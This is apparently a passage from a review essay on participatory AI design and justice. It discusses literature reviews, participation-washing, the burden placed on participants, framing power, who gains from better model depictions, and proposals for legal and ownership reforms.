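Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (human–computer interaction), reviewed research on participatory AI that explicitly concerns social justice. They searched for articles published between January 2019 and July 2025 that used the phrase "participatory AI" and had both "design" and "justice" in the abstract. The search found 202 articles, which they narrowed to 65 and then to 26. For each article, they asked why participation was sought, who organised it, who took part, what the participants designed, how they worked and at what stage. Most of these questions came from the Design Justice Principles, a list drawn up by a network of designers and activists.

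Twelve articles aimed to tackle discrimination and unequal power directly. Nine aimed to make AI more responsible, for example by working out with doctors how a diagnostic system should explain itself. Four aimed to give marginalised groups some control at particular moments. In ten articles, researchers and participants mainly exchanged information, while five articles attempted or recommended a partnership with shared power. Only eight included a statement about how the researchers' background might have affected the work.

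Eighteen of the 26 articles dealt with the stage at which people define the problem. This figure isn't directly comparable with the eight projects in 80 that let participants influence a system's purpose, because the two reviews counted different things. At least five of the eighteen present theories or methods, so an article that argues for early participation counts the same as a project that tried it.

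Participants rarely came from organisations that communities run themselves. In one exception, San Diego residents had formed a coalition to demand a say over "smart" streetlights that collect data, and one of the researchers sat on its steering committee. The researchers and the coalition held a hackathon and mocked up possible uses of the data. The coalition found the mock-ups most useful for explaining to other residents what was wrong with the city's plans. A coalition like this can also continue after the researchers leave, which a group recruited for one workshop usually can't.

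Lupetti and colleagues write that "not much has changed" since 1993, when designers hoped to become advocates for the people who would use their products. The articles they reviewed go back only to 2019, so this is their judgement rather than a result. They also describe real changes in how designers think. Many now question their own power, and some accept that a community may refuse a technology. The review does support their conclusion that justice in participatory AI is still more an ambition than a practice. They had hoped to showcase good methods and concede that they only partly succeeded.

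*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer atlas of 131 projects, records participation in formulating the problem in 85 projects and in governance in 72. Communities led 39 projects, and only six were public consultations. Most of the apparent contrast with earlier reviews probably arises because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions. The atlas therefore shows that a fair number of such projects exist, but not that they have become more common.

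Even in the atlas, people helped train the model in only 16 projects and helped develop it in nine. *Participatory AI: A Democratic Approach to Human-Centered AI* (2025) reports the same pattern in case studies of manufacturing and farming, where researchers made the technical choices. In an education project, however, students' annotations directly shaped how the model was specialised.

### Participation-washing and unpaid work

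In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned against participation-washing before most of these projects existed. They argue that machine learning already relies on an enormous amount of participation that hardly anyone calls participation. ImageNet's creators used photographers' pictures without asking them. Web users label images when they solve puzzles to prove they are human, and hospital staff work out how to fit new systems into their routines. Sloane and colleagues call this participation as work, and say that it often happens without consent, credit or pay. They distinguish it from participation as consultation, which is short-term, and participation as justice, which requires a long partnership. A company that calls its product participatory after one workshop draws attention to only a tiny fraction of the people who contributed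 to it.

Birhane and colleagues would not call all of this participation, because they hold that people must know they are participating. The disagreement makes little difference to the remedies, because Sloane and colleagues still want companies to tell people when their behaviour trains a system, offer an alternative, and pay those who choose to contribute.

They also argue that software companies make money by selling the same product in new places at little extra cost, while consultation is useful mainly where it happened. Suppose tenants in Glasgow help a company design a chatbot for their housing office. If the company then sells the chatbot in Marseille, where the law and the landlords are different, it must either pay for another round of consultation or rely on advice from people who have never lived there.

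People who knowingly join a project are working too. They give up evenings or wages, and some have to look at demeaning AI-generated pictures of people like them. The work also falls repeatedly on the same few organisations, because many researchers want to hear from the same small groups. For example, a charity for disabled people might receive 20 requests a year, each for one employee to attend three two-hour workshops and spend another six hours preparing. Accepting them all would take 240 hours, or six full working weeks. Payment would help, but the charity would still lose six weeks of its own work. Researchers could reduce the load by sharing transcripts, with permission, before asking the same questions again.

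### Who decides what the problem is

Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, placed recent projects on Arnstein's ladder and found that most of the projects informed or consulted participants, while few made them partners or gave them control. They also found that the wording of many papers hides how much power participants had. For example, "we designed the system with residents" could mean that residents chose the system's purpose or that they only tested its interface.

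Corbett and colleagues, cited by Lupetti and colleagues, point out that people may have more influence at some stages of an AI project than at others. Whoever formulates the problem, at the first stage, has framing power. Bondre, writing for an AI ethics institute in Munich, gives an example from Danish job centres. Data scientists there initially planned to build an algorithm that profiled unemployed people, while caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within the organisation, which more accurate profiles would not have resolved.

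Bondre adds that the way institutions fund projects makes refusal difficult. A grant to build a model comes with delivery deadlines, and researchers who conclude that nobody should build it may have trouble explaining this to the funder.

### Who gains when AI depicts a community better

Image generators often depict minorities inaccurately or insultingly, and developers have asked members of those groups to help. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, question whether the helpers benefit. They imagine Thuy, an activist in Vietnam who works to preserve her culture. A technology company pays her once to label photographs of Vietnamese artefacts, then keeps the data and the improved model. The company says that her community will gain from more accurate images. For Thuy and her neighbours to gain as users, several things must happen:

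1. The labels have to improve the model, and researchers do not yet fully understand how to turn community feedback into better images.
2. People in the community have to be able to afford the model. If the company charges for it, they will be buying back an improvement that their own labour made possible.
3. They also need a reliable internet connection and an interface they can use.

They might also gain without ever using the model, but this takes a longer chain:

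1. The labels again have to improve the model.
2. Advertisers, publishers or artists have to use it to make accurate pictures of Vietnamese people, which depends on what sells.
3. The people who see these pictures have to change their attitudes.
4. The new attitudes have to bring the community money, rights or political influence. Dalal and colleagues cite media scholars who found that being seen is not enough to do this.

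Even if each of these four steps had a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end would be about 24 per cent.

The harms can follow more directly. Once the model is accurate, a textbook publisher can stop paying Vietnamese people for advice, and anyone can make convincing fakes or violent images. The company could restrict such uses, but it might lose customers as a result.

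Dalal and colleagues stress that they invented Thuy's case, although they based it on their experience in research and industry. The case may also understate what she gains. She was paid, and someone who has spent years preserving a culture could reasonably value an accurate picture of it for its own sake. But she can weigh these gains only if she knows what the promised benefits depend on, so the company should tell her that before she agrees.

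Queer scholars noticed that voice-cloning tools imitated gay speakers less well than other speakers, but chose not to develop a better tool because people could use it to mock or monitor gay people. When a community wants to contribute, Dalal and colleagues suggest royalties, credit as authors, or licences like Te Hiku's.

### Why developers and agencies hold back

Developers often have reasons for limiting participation besides wanting to keep power. *Going public* (2023), an interview study of people in commercial AI labs, found that they saw participation as a way to make AI benefit society, but also as expensive and scattered across separate teams. There was concern about exploiting participants, and companies had no incentive to be open about what they were doing. The resulting efforts were piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions.

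It is also unclear whom to ask about the labs' general-purpose models, which almost anyone might use for almost anything. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) calls the resulting limit on any one community's influence a "participatory ceiling". A developer can let communities adapt a model for their own purposes, but Bondre warns that the adapted version may inherit the original's biases.

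The people Delgado and colleagues interviewed also mentioned deadlines and management targets. University researchers had to publish quickly and find new funding, and some projects had to fit into one semester. The law set other limits. An interviewee who worked on social welfare pointed out that children are affected by decisions they have no legal capacity to make.

Lack of expertise is a good reason to exclude people from choices that take training, such as which type of neural network to use. But people need no training to say how many honest claimants an office may investigate to catch one dishonest one, even though that choice can also reach the engineers as a technical setting, the threshold for flagging a case.

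European law does little to change these incentives. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, which explain its purpose, say that providers of AI systems should involve outside stakeholders in managing risks "when relevant", so a company that wants to avoid the expense can decide that involving them isn't relevant. The recitals also say that organisations using high-risk systems "could involve" stakeholders in assessing the impact.

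### The case for going beyond participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2022 that participation in AI design takes money and time, can lead to worse decisions, and lacks a strong enough justification to outweigh these drawbacks. Coercion might provide one, but in his view AI coerces people only where an institution such as a court already did. In *Beyond Participatory AI* (2024), Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies are forced to live with AI, because medicine, finance and the courts depend on it. That is a good reason for public control of AI in general, which Himmelreich also supports, but a weaker one for consulting people about every system.

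Maas and Moreno Inglés make a more persuasive argument about discretion. Subjects of a kind dictator may be treated well, but they have no guarantee that it will last. Similarly, a developer who can choose whom to invite, which comments to use and when to stop listening has as much power after a workshop as before it. They therefore want the law to require developers to include an independent person trained in involving stakeholders in the design process, and to disclose what participants said and how they responded. Participants could contest the developers' account.

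They also want researchers to look at who owns the data and computing power, and they suggest exploring cooperatives and other forms of shared ownership. These measures would supplement workshops and surveys, which would still be needed to find out what people think. Much would depend on whether the independent person had the authority to stop a release, since a company could otherwise publish participants' objections and release the system anyway.

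### What organisers can fix themselves

Organisers could address many of these criticisms without giving up any authority. They can pay participants properly, warn them about distressing material, meet them more than once and tell people in Thuy's position what the benefits depend on. Corbett and colleagues' complaint about vague writing may be the easiest to fix, since a paper could list the main decisions and who made each one. Working with an established community organisation takes longer and needs steadier funding, but a university can do it without changing who is in charge.

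Better participatory practice does not settle who sets the goal, who can stop the project or who owns the result. A skilled facilitator can ask caseworkers an open question, but if they answer that the job centre needs reorganising, someone with authority over it has to act. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check in writing but could not stop the pilot. Communities can be given partial authority, such as a veto over release or a contract that gives contributors a share of the income. The people who receive that authority should have to answer to the rest of the community, which may otherwise still have no say.

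### What the published record leaves out

A review can cover only projects that someone has written up. Lupetti and colleagues acknowledge that activists and community organisations do relevant work that never appears in academic venues. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and more than half of the projects in the atlas are in the United States, Britain, Canada or Kenya. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), which examined how 37 projects recruited participants, also drew mostly on the richer countries of the Global North. Company projects are probably missing too, because companies have little incentive to disclose them.

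The direction of this bias is unclear. Researchers may prefer to publish projects that went well, which would make participation look better than it is. But a community that builds a tool for its own use has little reason to write a conference paper about it, so the reviews may miss some of the projects where people had the most control.

The least documented part of these projects is what happened afterwards. The atlas gives an end year for only 29 of its 131 projects. Many of the others are still running, but at least 23 of the 52 projects not marked as active have no end date. An end date would not show whether anyone used the system or kept the promises made to participants. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* is unusual in saying openly that this question is still unanswered. Researchers met the same participants twice in only 18 of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, so few had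 an easy opportunity to ask them.

Sloane and colleagues proposed a searchable database of failed design projects, especially those in which participation failed. Mushkani's atlas could serve part of this purpose, because outsiders can dispute an entry or comment on it. If former participants knew the atlas existed, they could use it to report that a promised system never arrived.
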